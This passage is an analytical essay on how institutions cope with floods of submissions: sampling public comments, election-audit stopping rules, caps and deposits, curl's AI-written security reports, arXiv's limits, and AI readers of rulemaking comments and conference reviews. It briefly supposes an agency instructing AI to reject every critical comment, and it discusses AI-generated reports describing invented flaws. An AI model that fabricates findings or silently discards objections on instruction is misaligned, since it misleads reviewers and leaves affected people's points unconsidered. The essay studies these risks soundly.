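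Getting more people to respond is the surest protection against non-response. If *d* people deny sending a comment, *s* stay silent and the sample has *n* people, the share of false comments in the sample lies between *d*/*n* and (*d* + *s*)/*n*. The width of that range is the share who stayed silent. The table compares the district's check with two imaginary ones, in which staff choose people at random and keep trying to reach them by email, telephone and post.

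| Check | Contacted | Replied | Denied | Possible share in the sample | Margin for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast district | 172 | 5 | 3 | 1.7% to 98.8% | Unknown |
| Large check with follow-up | 400 | 280 | 168 | 42% to 72% | About 5 points either side |
| Small check with intensive follow-up | 60 | 54 | 32 | 53% to 63% | About 13 points either side |

The check of 60 people would have been far more informative than the district's, even though it would have started with about a third as many names. GAO's *Calculating and Reporting Survey Response Rates* similarly advises planning intensive follow-up or starting with a smaller sample if few people are likely to reply.

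Statistical corrections are a weaker substitute. The usual one gives more weight to replies from groups that answered less often, such as residents of one county. *Using Incentives to Reduce Nonresponse Bias in the American Housing Survey*, a plan for a federal survey with falling response rates, cautions that reweighting is not guaranteed to remove the bias. Reweighting by county would not help if, within each county, victims and real senders replied at different rates. Auerbach (2025) proposes a method for surveys in which what is being measured affects who takes part, as when unhappy employees skip a survey about job satisfaction. The method uses when replies arrive to estimate what the missing people would have said, but five replies are too few to show any pattern over time.

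In March 2026 the district was considering a "more aggressive" check and a secure portal for future comments.

### Stopping rules from election audits

Anyone who checks a sample has to decide when to stop, and the check is worth little if they can stop whenever they like the answer. One good solution is the risk-limiting audit, which election officials use to check paper ballots. They set a risk limit in advance, often 5%, which is the maximum chance that the audit will end without a full hand count if the reported winner actually lost.

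*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes one such method. Suppose the reported result gives the winner 60% of the votes in a two-way race. Officials start with a score of 1. Each ballot they draw for the winner multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand.

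In a tied race, half the draws would multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so the score would stay at 1 on average and have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported 60% is accurate, the audit takes about 150 ballots on average. At 52% it takes nearly 3,800, because a close result needs much more evidence.

An agency could use the same kind of rule before relying on a count of supporters. Suppose it wants to be confident that fewer than 5% of the names are false, and expects the true figure to be about 1%. Each confirmed name multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each false one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The agency can stop checking when the score reaches 20, which takes 73 confirmations in a row, plus about 39 more for each false name. It commits in advance to stop quoting the total if the score never reaches 20. A campaign with 1% false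 names would pass after about 120 checks on average.

People who don't reply are again the difficulty. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) treat each ballot that auditors cannot find as if it counted against the reported winner. Under that rule, the name of everyone who ignored the agency's message would count as false, and hardly any campaign would pass. The rule is practical only if officials can check a name without the person's help, for example against a confirmation code entered at filing. Washington's sign-in records contain nothing comparable to the paper ballots that serve this purpose in elections.

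### Searching for one important comment

One ballot can't change an election unless the race is almost tied, but one comment can sink a rule. If *k* important comments are somewhere in a docket of *N* and officials read *n* at random, the chance that they read at least one of the important ones is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The IRS posted 44,821 comments on its digital asset rule. At five minutes each, reading a random sample of 1,000 would have taken 83 hours, compared with 3,735 hours for all of them. The sample would have had about a 2% chance of including any particular important comment, and about a 20% chance of including at least one of ten. But an agency has to answer every important comment, and even if there were only two, the chance of the sample including both would have been about 1 in 2,000.

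A sample picks up common arguments but tends to miss a flaw that only one engineer noticed. If 200 people independently raise the same objection, a sample of 1,000 will include it about 99% of the time. A sample with nothing important in it doesn't give much reassurance either. If the docket held 132 important comments, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

Reading only a sample of comments conflicts with an agency's legal duties. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) states that agencies must "process, read, and analyze the comments received". The duty to respond, which Levin now calls an expected step in rulemaking, applies to any significant comment, however few people made it. Judges enforce this duty. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington ordered the Department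 of Energy to address three categories of comments on its efficiency standards for commercial boilers, as Judge Wilkins (2023) recounts in a later opinion for the court. If the department had read only a sample, it could have missed a whole category that only a few people had raised.

Courts do not appear to have ruled on a case in which an agency openly read only a sample of comments. The Conference's earlier advice that nobody has to read every copy of a form letter would be a poor defence of this practice, because an official who reads a sample cannot be sure what each unread letter contains, as she could with identical copies. Sampling to check names is legally much safer, since GAO confirms that agencies do not have to verify commenters' identities.

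An agency that reads every submission can still use a sample to check its reviewers. In the earlier example of a review office, reviewers missed ten serious errors among 1,000 items, and 90 among 3,000 after the volume tripled. If a second reviewer had carefully re-read 300 randomly chosen items that the first had passed, she would have found about three errors before the surge and about nine after it. This is one of the few practical ways to detect nominal review before the missed errors do damage, though it takes reviewer time that the office is already short of.

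### Reading some groups more closely than others

Officials can do better than a plain random sample if they first divide the submissions into groups, called strata, by something they can see without reading. The South Coast district received more than 30,000 written comments, about 20,000 of them through CiviClick. Suppose staff had checked 200 from each group and found that 60% of the CiviClick emails and 6% of the others were false. To get the share for all 30,000, they would weight each result by the size of its group:

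(2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 42%.

Pooling the 400 answers without weights would give 33%, because the smaller group makes up half the sample. Stratifying also lets staff see which group has the problem.

Researchers already divide comments this way to study their content. The GW Regulatory Studies Center used a stratified sample of comments to the Environmental Protection Agency to analyze what people said about existing regulations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* excluded all 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found such comments unlikely to be substantive. Individuals wrote about 80% of the excluded comments. Nearly all the rest were form comments, with a median length of 113 words.

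An agency might read every longer comment and a tenth of the short ones, which would save a lot of time. But if it received about 10,000 short comments and one in a thousand made an important point, it should expect to miss about nine of those ten. An important point can be short, like the ten-word sentence about the seal nursery in the angling club example.

Risk-weighted sampling sets each submission's chance of selection by how likely the submission is to matter and how much harm missing it would do. A long engineering report might have a chance of 1, so that somebody always reads it, and a two-line note a chance of 0.02. To estimate totals, officials count each finding as 1 divided by the submission's chance of selection, so one false name on a two-line note counts as 50. Every submission should have some chance of selection. Otherwise, officials would never discover that they had misjudged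 a kind of submission they never read.

These methods direct limited review time to where it will probably do the most good. But the weights are based on outward signs such as length and format, which in Achim's model stop being informative once anyone can easily imitate them.

### How senders respond to sampling

Senders change what they send when they know how officials choose which submissions to check. If an agency reads everything over two pages, a campaign can have a language model stretch each letter to three, so the group set aside for full reading fills up with padded letters. If officials check a fixed number of names from each upload account, a contractor can put the stolen names in one large upload and only genuine comments in the others. If officials email a sample of senders, a contractor can register the mailboxes itself and confirm every comment.

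A purely random draw is harder to evade, as long as officials make it after the submissions are in. Colorado's election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose ballots for an audit, but only after the counties have finalized their records. An agency could likewise close the docket, publish a list of everything in it and then draw the sample. Dishonest suppliers would run a real risk of exposure. If a tenth of the names in an upload are stolen and the agency gets truthful answers from 50 people drawn at random from it, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one is a victim. Finding one would give the agency good reason to investigate the upload, even though it had not identified most of the false comments.

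When officials choose what to read at random, though, senders gain from sending more, which is the fourth premise of the overload argument. In the docket of 44,821, someone who submits her point once has about a 2% chance of an official seeing it. If she has a chatbot write 50 versions, different enough that software doesn't group them, her chance rises to about 68%. If every commenter does the same, the docket grows to 2.2 million comments, and each person's chance falls back to about 2%.

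## Limiting submissions and removing the reward for them

A commenter sends 50 versions of one point when the extra versions take almost no effort and improve her chances. An institution can discourage this by capping the number of submissions per sender, by taking away what the sender hopes to gain, or by attaching a burden to each submission. The burden can be a fee, a deposit that the sender loses if the submission is worthless, work that the sender must do first, or a risk to the sender's reputation.

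### When sending more stops paying

Suppose a submission succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *R* to the sender, and each submission costs *c* to produce. Sending another one pays as long as

pR > c.

Imagine a software project that pays $500 for each valid report of a security flaw. A careful researcher spends ten hours on each report, which is $300 of her time, and is right 80% of the time, so she gains $100 per report on average. Another sender asks a chatbot to find a flaw and forwards the answer unchecked, which costs him $2. Only 4% of his reports are right, but they still earn an average of $20 per report sent, so he gains $18 on each and can send hundreds.

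| Measure | Careless sender's gain per report | Careful researcher's gain per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 | $100 |
| Cap of two reports a month | $18 | $100 |
| Fee of $20 | −$2 | $80 |
| Deposit of $20, returned if the report is right | −$1.20 | $96 |
| No payment for reports | −$2 | −$300 |

The cap limits the careless sender to $36 a month, but each report still earns him money, so he has a reason to open more accounts unless the project checks identities. The deposit works best here because people who are usually right rarely lose it. Ending payments stops the careless sender, but the careful researcher loses far more income than he does, and she will stop too unless she has another motive, such as her professional reputation.

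The project could also require a working demonstration of the flaw, but this deters careless senders only while a convincing demonstration is hard to fake. Threatening to ban people who send bad reports lowers their expected gain by the chance of getting caught times the value of what they would lose. They would lose almost nothing if they could open a new account the next day.

### Security reports to curl

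The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, tried several of these measures. Its creator and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, in devices including phones, cars and games consoles. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a seven-person security team that was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one team member.

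About one in six security reports sent to curl used to describe a real flaw. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave to open-source developers. One report from May 2025 included a demonstration and debugger output, but the output was made up and the function said to contain the flaw did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on that report.

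He first added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return under new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the reports. So the project stopped paying for reports. It announced the decision in late January 2026, effective 1 February, and at the same time moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them privately, to GitHub, where developers work on curl's code.

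On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested that ending the payments "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he called the move to GitHub a mistake, and in March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments. By April, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, as in 2024. Many more of the others described real bugs that were not security flaws. Nearly all the reporters now used AI.

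### Why the reports improved

Ending the payments should have driven away people who were sending curl guesses in the hope of $10,000, but it can't explain why people found almost eight times as many real vulnerabilities afterward. If curl had received 100 reports in some period of 2025, four would have been valid. In an equal period after the change, it would have received 200 reports, of which 31 would have been valid. The number that were not confirmed vulnerabilities would have risen from 96 to 169. Many of those 169 reports would have described real bugs, so ending the payments may still have reduced the number of invented flaws.

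Better AI tools can explain that, and other projects' experience supports this. In an informal poll, developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which his decision about curl's payments could not have caused elsewhere. The earlier junk reports didn't depend on payment either. At Stenberg's talk, a developer whose project had never paid for reports said they had increased by 600%.

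So better tools probably account for most of the change, and ending payments probably accounts for some of the fall in junk, though how much is unknown. A comparison with projects that kept paying would help separate the two effects, especially if it counted invented flaws and real bugs separately.

### Too many good reports

The improvement in reports did not ease the maintainers' workload. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, Stenberg (2026) notes that better reports take longer to process, from hours to days each. A reviewer can close a report about a function that doesn't exist fairly quickly, but when a report plausibly describes a strange combination of real settings, someone has to reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could use it, and often explain why an attacker couldn't.

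In October 2026, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release (*Daniel's week*, Stenberg's newsletter, 16 October 2026). About ten new reports a day then arrived over a weekend and the following days (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). A full week at that rate would bring 70 reports, about 20 times the 2025 rate. At four hours each, handling them would take 280 hours, or 40 hours from each member of a team of seven.

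Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the common advice to ignore reports made with AI. Most are accurate, he says, if much too wordy, and ignoring a real vulnerability leaves curl's users exposed. The project cannot dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses to list a real one in the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it.

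In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) instead announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of recent reports had turned out to be below high severity. He acknowledged that the change doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The curl project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, whether or not the contributor uses AI.

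The maintainers still want to know about flaws, and they asked for more reports. After the AI company Anthropic found a serious vulnerability in curl, the project joined Anthropic's free-standing scanning programme for open-source software and received 45 findings at once. By 14 November 2026, the team considered five of them confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs (*Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026). A second batch of 25 arrived in early December, and the team put off all work on it until after the next release (*Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026).

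A review queue can therefore saturate even if most submissions are good. Deterring junk lowers the number of submissions, λ, but if better ones replace it, the review time for each, *t*, can rise. A deposit wouldn't help much either, because people who send accurate reports would get their money back. Requiring a fix with every report would probably save little time, because most of the work is in deciding whether there is a problem. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed one.

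### The growth in scientific papers

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, faces a similar increase. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in each period, growing just under 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

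Part of the growth comes from each author writing more. Naito cites a study of over two million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues. In that study, authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background.

Volunteer moderators check whether submissions to arXiv meet its scholarly standards, a much lighter review than a journal's. Over the past year arXiv has tried several ways to reduce their work:

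- **October 2025.** Authors of review articles and position papers in computer science had to show that a journal or conference had already accepted them. The Decoder reports arXiv's complaint that many of the reviews were little more than an "annotated bibliography".
- **January 2026.** New authors needed an endorsement from an established one. Previously an academic email address had been enough.
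- **May 2026.** Authors who submitted unchecked AI output risked a one-year suspension.
- **October 2026.** Each submitter could send two new papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time.

The 2025 rule makes a quickly written review article much less rewarding, since its author can't post it until it has been accepted elsewhere. But it also shifts the work of reviewing these articles to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers too.

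The suspension hurts an author's reputation. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" to impose it, such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction from the chatbot left in the text. If a year's access is worth 30 times as much to an author as one hasty paper, a chance of getting caught above about 3% should deter them. But an author can avoid the penalty by checking the references and deleting stray instructions, so the rule discourages carelessness more than it discourages submitting many papers.

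arXiv's monthly cap directly limits the number of submissions. Moderators could already limit individual submitters at their discretion, and arXiv calls the general cap a "stopgap" while it improves its procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

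Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase from September was over 4%, slightly more than the average monthly growth of the previous two years. One month is too short to establish a trend, and the increase might have been larger without the cap.

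A small effect on total submissions would not be surprising. If 300 people had each been sending ten papers a month and the cap limited each of them to two, that would remove 2,400 papers, about 6% of September's total, and two months of growth at the recent rate would replace them. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can have different co-authors submit, as the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out. The time other authors wait for a moderator is a better test of the cap than total submissions.

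### The Flow-by-Flow proposal

A cap on the number of papers ignores their length and complexity. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito proposes limiting the work that submissions create for reviewers without first judging their content. Human judges would use the time the system is meant to save, while an AI judge could make mistakes, and senders could learn to satisfy it.

Patent offices already charge for features they can count. Applicants respond to these fees, but they tend to move the burden to whatever is cheapest. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it raised its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In the United States, where extra claims cost money but extra length costs little, patent descriptions have been getting longer for two decades.

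Naito's score therefore combines several counts, such as claims, pages and cited references. It divides each count *f* by the median *m* for past submissions in the same field, replaces any result below 1 with 1, and multiplies the results:

S = Π max(1, fᵢ/mᵢ)^wᵢ.

The weights *w* reflect how much each feature adds to review time, which an office would estimate from its own records. Suppose the medians are 15 claims, 30 pages and 20 references, and all the weights are 1. An application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references scores about 53. An application at or below all three medians scores 1. Having few claims can't cancel out a very long description, because no factor can fall below 1.

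The office also fixes the total hours its reviewers work each week. A verified person's submission goes straight into the queue if it is within a personal allowance and scores below a threshold. For anything else, the submitter must first spend time waiting, separately for each submission and longer for higher scores. If the basic wait were one hour and the threshold score 10, the application above would require 5.3 hours. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because some applicants are thousands of times richer than others, but nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. A company could pay people to wait, but it would need more of them to submit more.

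The limit on hours protects reviewers from having to rush, but it doesn't prevent a backlog. If demand grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, an office that is just keeping up today will, in five years, be able to admit only 27% of the work without its backlog growing. Naito acknowledges this and presents the design as a way to delay overload. In simulations, overload came a median of three years later than with added reviewers and better tools alone. The inputs were assumed ranges, not measurements, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years.

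Naito also assumes that a binding limit on submissions stops their number from growing, which is true only if the number of submitters stays the same. With a monthly cap of two papers per author, 10,000 new authors could still add 20,000 papers a month.

Counting has a more immediate disadvantage for a project like curl, because a long report with many attachments might describe the most dangerous flaw of the year, and delaying it would leave users exposed. The curl team instead sorts reports by severity, which requires someone to judge their content. Stenberg was willing to let reporters make the first guess at severity because they almost never understate a problem.

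### The burden on honest senders

Caps most restrict people who have a lot to submit and are usually right. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's policy, argues that scientists working with AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, so the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteers have. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a wrong rejection also does more harm to an author with several papers ready.

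A limit on how many submissions each contributor can have open, like curl's limit of two pull requests, is gentler. A contributor whose changes take a day to review can send two a day, while one whose changes take two weeks can send only one a week on average. The limit also slows new submissions automatically when reviewers fall behind. But it can stop a good contributor from submitting more because the reviewers are busy with other people's work.

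Fees fall hardest on the poor, and a fee high enough to restrain a large company would exclude many individuals. Deposits are fairer in principle, but the sender must have the money and trust the reviewer to return it. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying $20 if it proved real. At the old success rate of one in six, reporters would have lost an average of $6.67 per report, although most of the wrong reports in those years were presumably honest mistakes.

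Waiting is also unfair, because five hours matter much more to a nurse who works night shifts and looks after a parent than to someone with a quiet office and a laptop.

All these burdens are harder to justify for public comments. An author can take a rejected paper to another journal, but a person who objects to a federal rule has only one agency to write to. If an agency capped the number of comments per person, it might refuse one that identified a fatal mistake in the rule, and a court would probably not accept the cap as an excuse for failing to consider it.

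A fee would discourage useful comments as well as useless ones, because commenters receive little of the benefit. Suppose an engineer notices an error in a draft rule that would cost the public $10 million. She thinks her comment has a 5% chance of getting it corrected, and the correction would be worth $50 to her. Her expected gain is $2.50, so a $5 fee would make commenting a loss, even though the comment is worth $500,000 to the public on average. A trade association whose members would share millions of dollars from a change in the rule would hardly notice the fee.

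Naito answers objections about access by arguing that a right to submit does not include a right to immediate processing. This argument works for patents because an application can keep its filing date while it waits. But an agency has to consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing it, so making the comments wait would delay the rule without reducing the amount of reading.

Removing rewards is easier to reconcile with open participation than limiting submissions is. When the General Services Administration removed the field that let a sender claim to represent 999,999 people, it eliminated an easy way to inflate the totals on Regulations.gov while still letting everyone comment.

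## Using AI to read submissions

Agencies can hardly cap public comments or charge for them, but they can have AI do some of the reading. The overload argument's second premise, that review capacity grows slowly, is usually true of human reviewers because hiring and training them takes months. A language model can read a whole docket overnight for very little money. How much this helps depends on how much judgement the agency also hands over to the model.

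### Four tasks for an AI reader

Suppose the agency planning the speed limit in the estuary receives 10,000 letters, all worded differently, and only one mentions that the map omits the seal nursery. The table lists four tasks the agency could give to AI, starting with the one that leaves the least judgement to the AI.

| Task | A possible mistake | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by topic | The letter goes to the fishing specialist instead of the wildlife specialist | The fishing specialist, on reading it |
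| Summarising | The summary mentions the anglers' support but not the seals | Only someone who checks the summary against the letters |
| Ranking for human attention | The letter comes 9,000th, and staff stop reading at 1,000 | Nobody, unless staff also read some low-ranked letters |
| Deciding | The AI treats the nursery as irrelevant, and the agency never answers the point | The sender, who might challenge the final rule in court |

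If somebody reads every category, a sorting mistake wastes only a few minutes. A bad summary can leave out a fact the agency needed, and the omission is hard to spot because an incomplete summary reads as smoothly as a complete one. When AI ranks letters, people still make the judgements, but a letter ranked too low for staff to reach is in effect rejected. A bad summary or a bad ranking could leave a significant objection unanswered and lead a court to strike down the rule.

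An agency has to answer every significant comment, so even a low rate of missed comments is a problem. If a docket contains 20 significant comments and the AI has a 97% chance of passing each one to staff, the chance that staff see all 20 is 54% (0.97²⁰, if the misses are independent).

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests testing AI on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. This is worth doing, but a test of ordinary size leaves a lot of doubt. If the AI found 97 of 100 comments known to be significant, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 91.5% to 99.4%, and its chance of catching all the significant comments in a docket with 20 of them could be anywhere from 17% to 89%. Ascher argues that agencies should not use AI where checking its output takes as much effort as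 doing the work. He thinks it is not yet clear whether checking would take less effort for large dockets, because staff may have to read the comments themselves to find out whether a summary is complete.

People miss comments too, particularly when they have 40,000 to read. A fair test would be to hide the same 100 comments in a large docket and give it to the officials or contractors who would otherwise do the reading.

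### Agency tools in 2026

Agency officials were delegating the work of reading comments long before language models existed. At a panel in July, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories (GovExec, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), uses AI for this because reading comments by hand takes analysts a lot of time and effort, according to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the HHS list of AI projects. The Department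 of Transportation uses AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. CDO Magazine quotes its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, as saying that the department receives tens of thousands of comments on complicated rules and needs to "digest those quickly". The department has also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in February 2026 (Undark, 2026).

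For an agency that has to answer arguments, the least useful way to sort submissions is by whether they support or oppose a proposal. If a biologist writes "I support the speed limit, but your map is wrong," her letter belongs in the "support" pile, and an official who expects only praise there may never open it.

Staff who handle comments have mixed feelings about these tools. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson) draws on 26 interviews at eight state agencies in Oregon and Washington and three federal agencies. Interviewees hoped that AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them take better account of public views. They worried about inaccurate summaries, lost nuance, output that changes from one run to the next, and the time needed to check it all. They also worried that managers would expect more work instead of better work, and that staff would lose writing and critical thinking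 skills.

One interviewee who likes AI uses it as an index and then reads the letters: "I'm relying on it to tell me this is where to look." She loses a minute if the AI points to the wrong passage, but she may never find out about a relevant one it missed. Another interviewee didn't want to give up contact with people's concerns to save time. These interviews are too few to show how common such views are, but the worry about checking matches Ascher's.

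ACUS, which advises agencies on procedure, is now studying these practices. On 26 October 2026 it asked for public comments on how agencies process comments. According to a short summary listed in PRIA's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026), ACUS is asking how agencies could better collect, share and answer comments, and responses are due by 28 December. The request appears to be part of the project for which ACUS sought consultants in April. According to Notice & Comment, that project also covers how agencies organise the work, how they use contractors, and how they buy and use AI to analyse comments and develop responses. The consultants will present their work to the full Conference in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will be choosing tools without ACUS's advice for at least another year.

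### Whether an agency has considered a comment that nobody read

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant matter in the comments, but it was written when only people could do so. Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that nothing in the Act forbids agencies to use AI. An agency must base its final rule on evidence, respond to significant comments and explain the rule coherently. If the rule appears from its text to meet these requirements, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI. They add that agencies already receive so many comments that they frequently hire contractors to read and summarise them.

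On this view, an agency could satisfy the law without officials opening most of the letters, as long as AI found every significant objection and the agency answered them all. If AI missed one, the agency would be in as much trouble as if an employee had missed it. Jones and Ünel warn, however, that a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may doubt them more after learning that AI helped write them.

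In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida objects that such compliance could be hollow. Her example is a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the responses, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might see unusually detailed replies even though nobody at the department had read the best comments in full, thought about them or discussed them with a colleague. Such nominal review would undermine Levin's argument that having to write an answer makes someone consider the comment.

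Aida adds that an agency could tell AI to reject every critical comment. An employee with the same orders might develop doubts while drafting, but AI tends to follow its instructions. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer on the July panel, feared that officials could use AI to discard comments that mention race or gender. He pointed out that government staff had asked ChatGPT to judge whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes, using fewer than 120 characters for each grant. Neither Aida nor Walter says that an agency has already used AI to reject comments in these ways.

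Jones and Ünel are probably right about how courts will rule, since judges mostly see the published rule and not how the submissions were read. Another speaker on the July panel, Lauren McFerran of the Tech Institute at the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, said that advanced AI could cause problems in court because people don't necessarily know how it reached a result. That concern is serious when AI decides what the rule should say, but much weaker when AI finds an argument and an official works out the reply, because the official can explain her own reasons.

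Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. In a separate post, Ascher says that the Act doesn't obviously require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but that they probably have to give a reasoned reply to comments that make a legal or policy case for disclosure. A commenter can therefore at least raise the question in the public record.

### AI reviews at a scientific conference

Scientific conferences have tested AI readers more thoroughly. AAAI, a large conference on AI research, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 reviewers, nearly three times as many as the previous year. Institutions that can recruit volunteers can therefore expand human review quickly, although recruiting so widely tends to bring in less experienced reviewers.

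*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers also gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The system examined each paper in five separate stages, covering its story (the problem and how the paper frames it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

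The conference labelled the AI reviews and sent them out alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewer.

Authors and committee members then returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead was in identifying technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points higher. Respondents rated them worse on the other three, saying they overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

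Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written answers was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. People also complained that its reviews were too long and that it sometimes misread equations and tables.

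These ratings come from people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews AI had written. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because authors wanted detailed suggestions and the committee wanted help with a decision. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by inserting errors into papers. It caught 64% of 783 errors, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). The stage that looked specifically for errors of significance had caught 53%, so the system lost some of its own findings when it compiled the final review. An agency that asks AI to condense a docket in several steps could lose a comment in the same way. AI both wrote the errors and judged whether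 the reviews had caught them, so the rates for real mistakes may differ.

### How scientists judged individual criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

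On a score that combined all three judgements, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper got 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human reviewers. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than those reviewers, but the models' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. In one example, an AI read a chemistry paper's source code and found that a central calculation could crash as the simulation grew.

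The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms and had to support each with quotations, whereas the human reviewers averaged almost nine and had no such instructions. All the papers were also good enough to be published in *Nature* journals, so the study provides little evidence of how well AI recognises worthless work. But these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

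The scientists' comments showed that the models had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three of these weaknesses caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models didn't know a subfield's usual methods, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious. Not knowing a field's methods would matter in rulemaking too, where a comment may depend on how a particular industry measures something.

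Human reviewing is not a very high standard either. Kim and colleagues recall that in 2014 and 2021 the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

### Reviews that reviewers left to AI

AAAI disclosed which reviews came from AI, but some reviewers use AI without saying so, sometimes against explicit guidance. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, ran its detector on all of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of them in full.

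The result depends on the detector. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 600 of the 15,900 flagged reviews would be mistakes, which would barely change the total. Pangram also had a commercial interest in reporting a striking number, although Jabarian and Imas had found its detector the most accurate of those they tested.

A detector's larger limitation is that it examines only the wording. It could flag a reviewer who studied a paper for four hours and had AI turn her notes into prose, as well as one who uploaded the paper to an AI and pasted in its output without assessing the paper himself.

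ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the AI-written reviews were spread at random, about one paper in five had at least two of them. When those reviews agreed, the person deciding on the paper might have taken them for independent opinions.

### Why several AI readers add little protection

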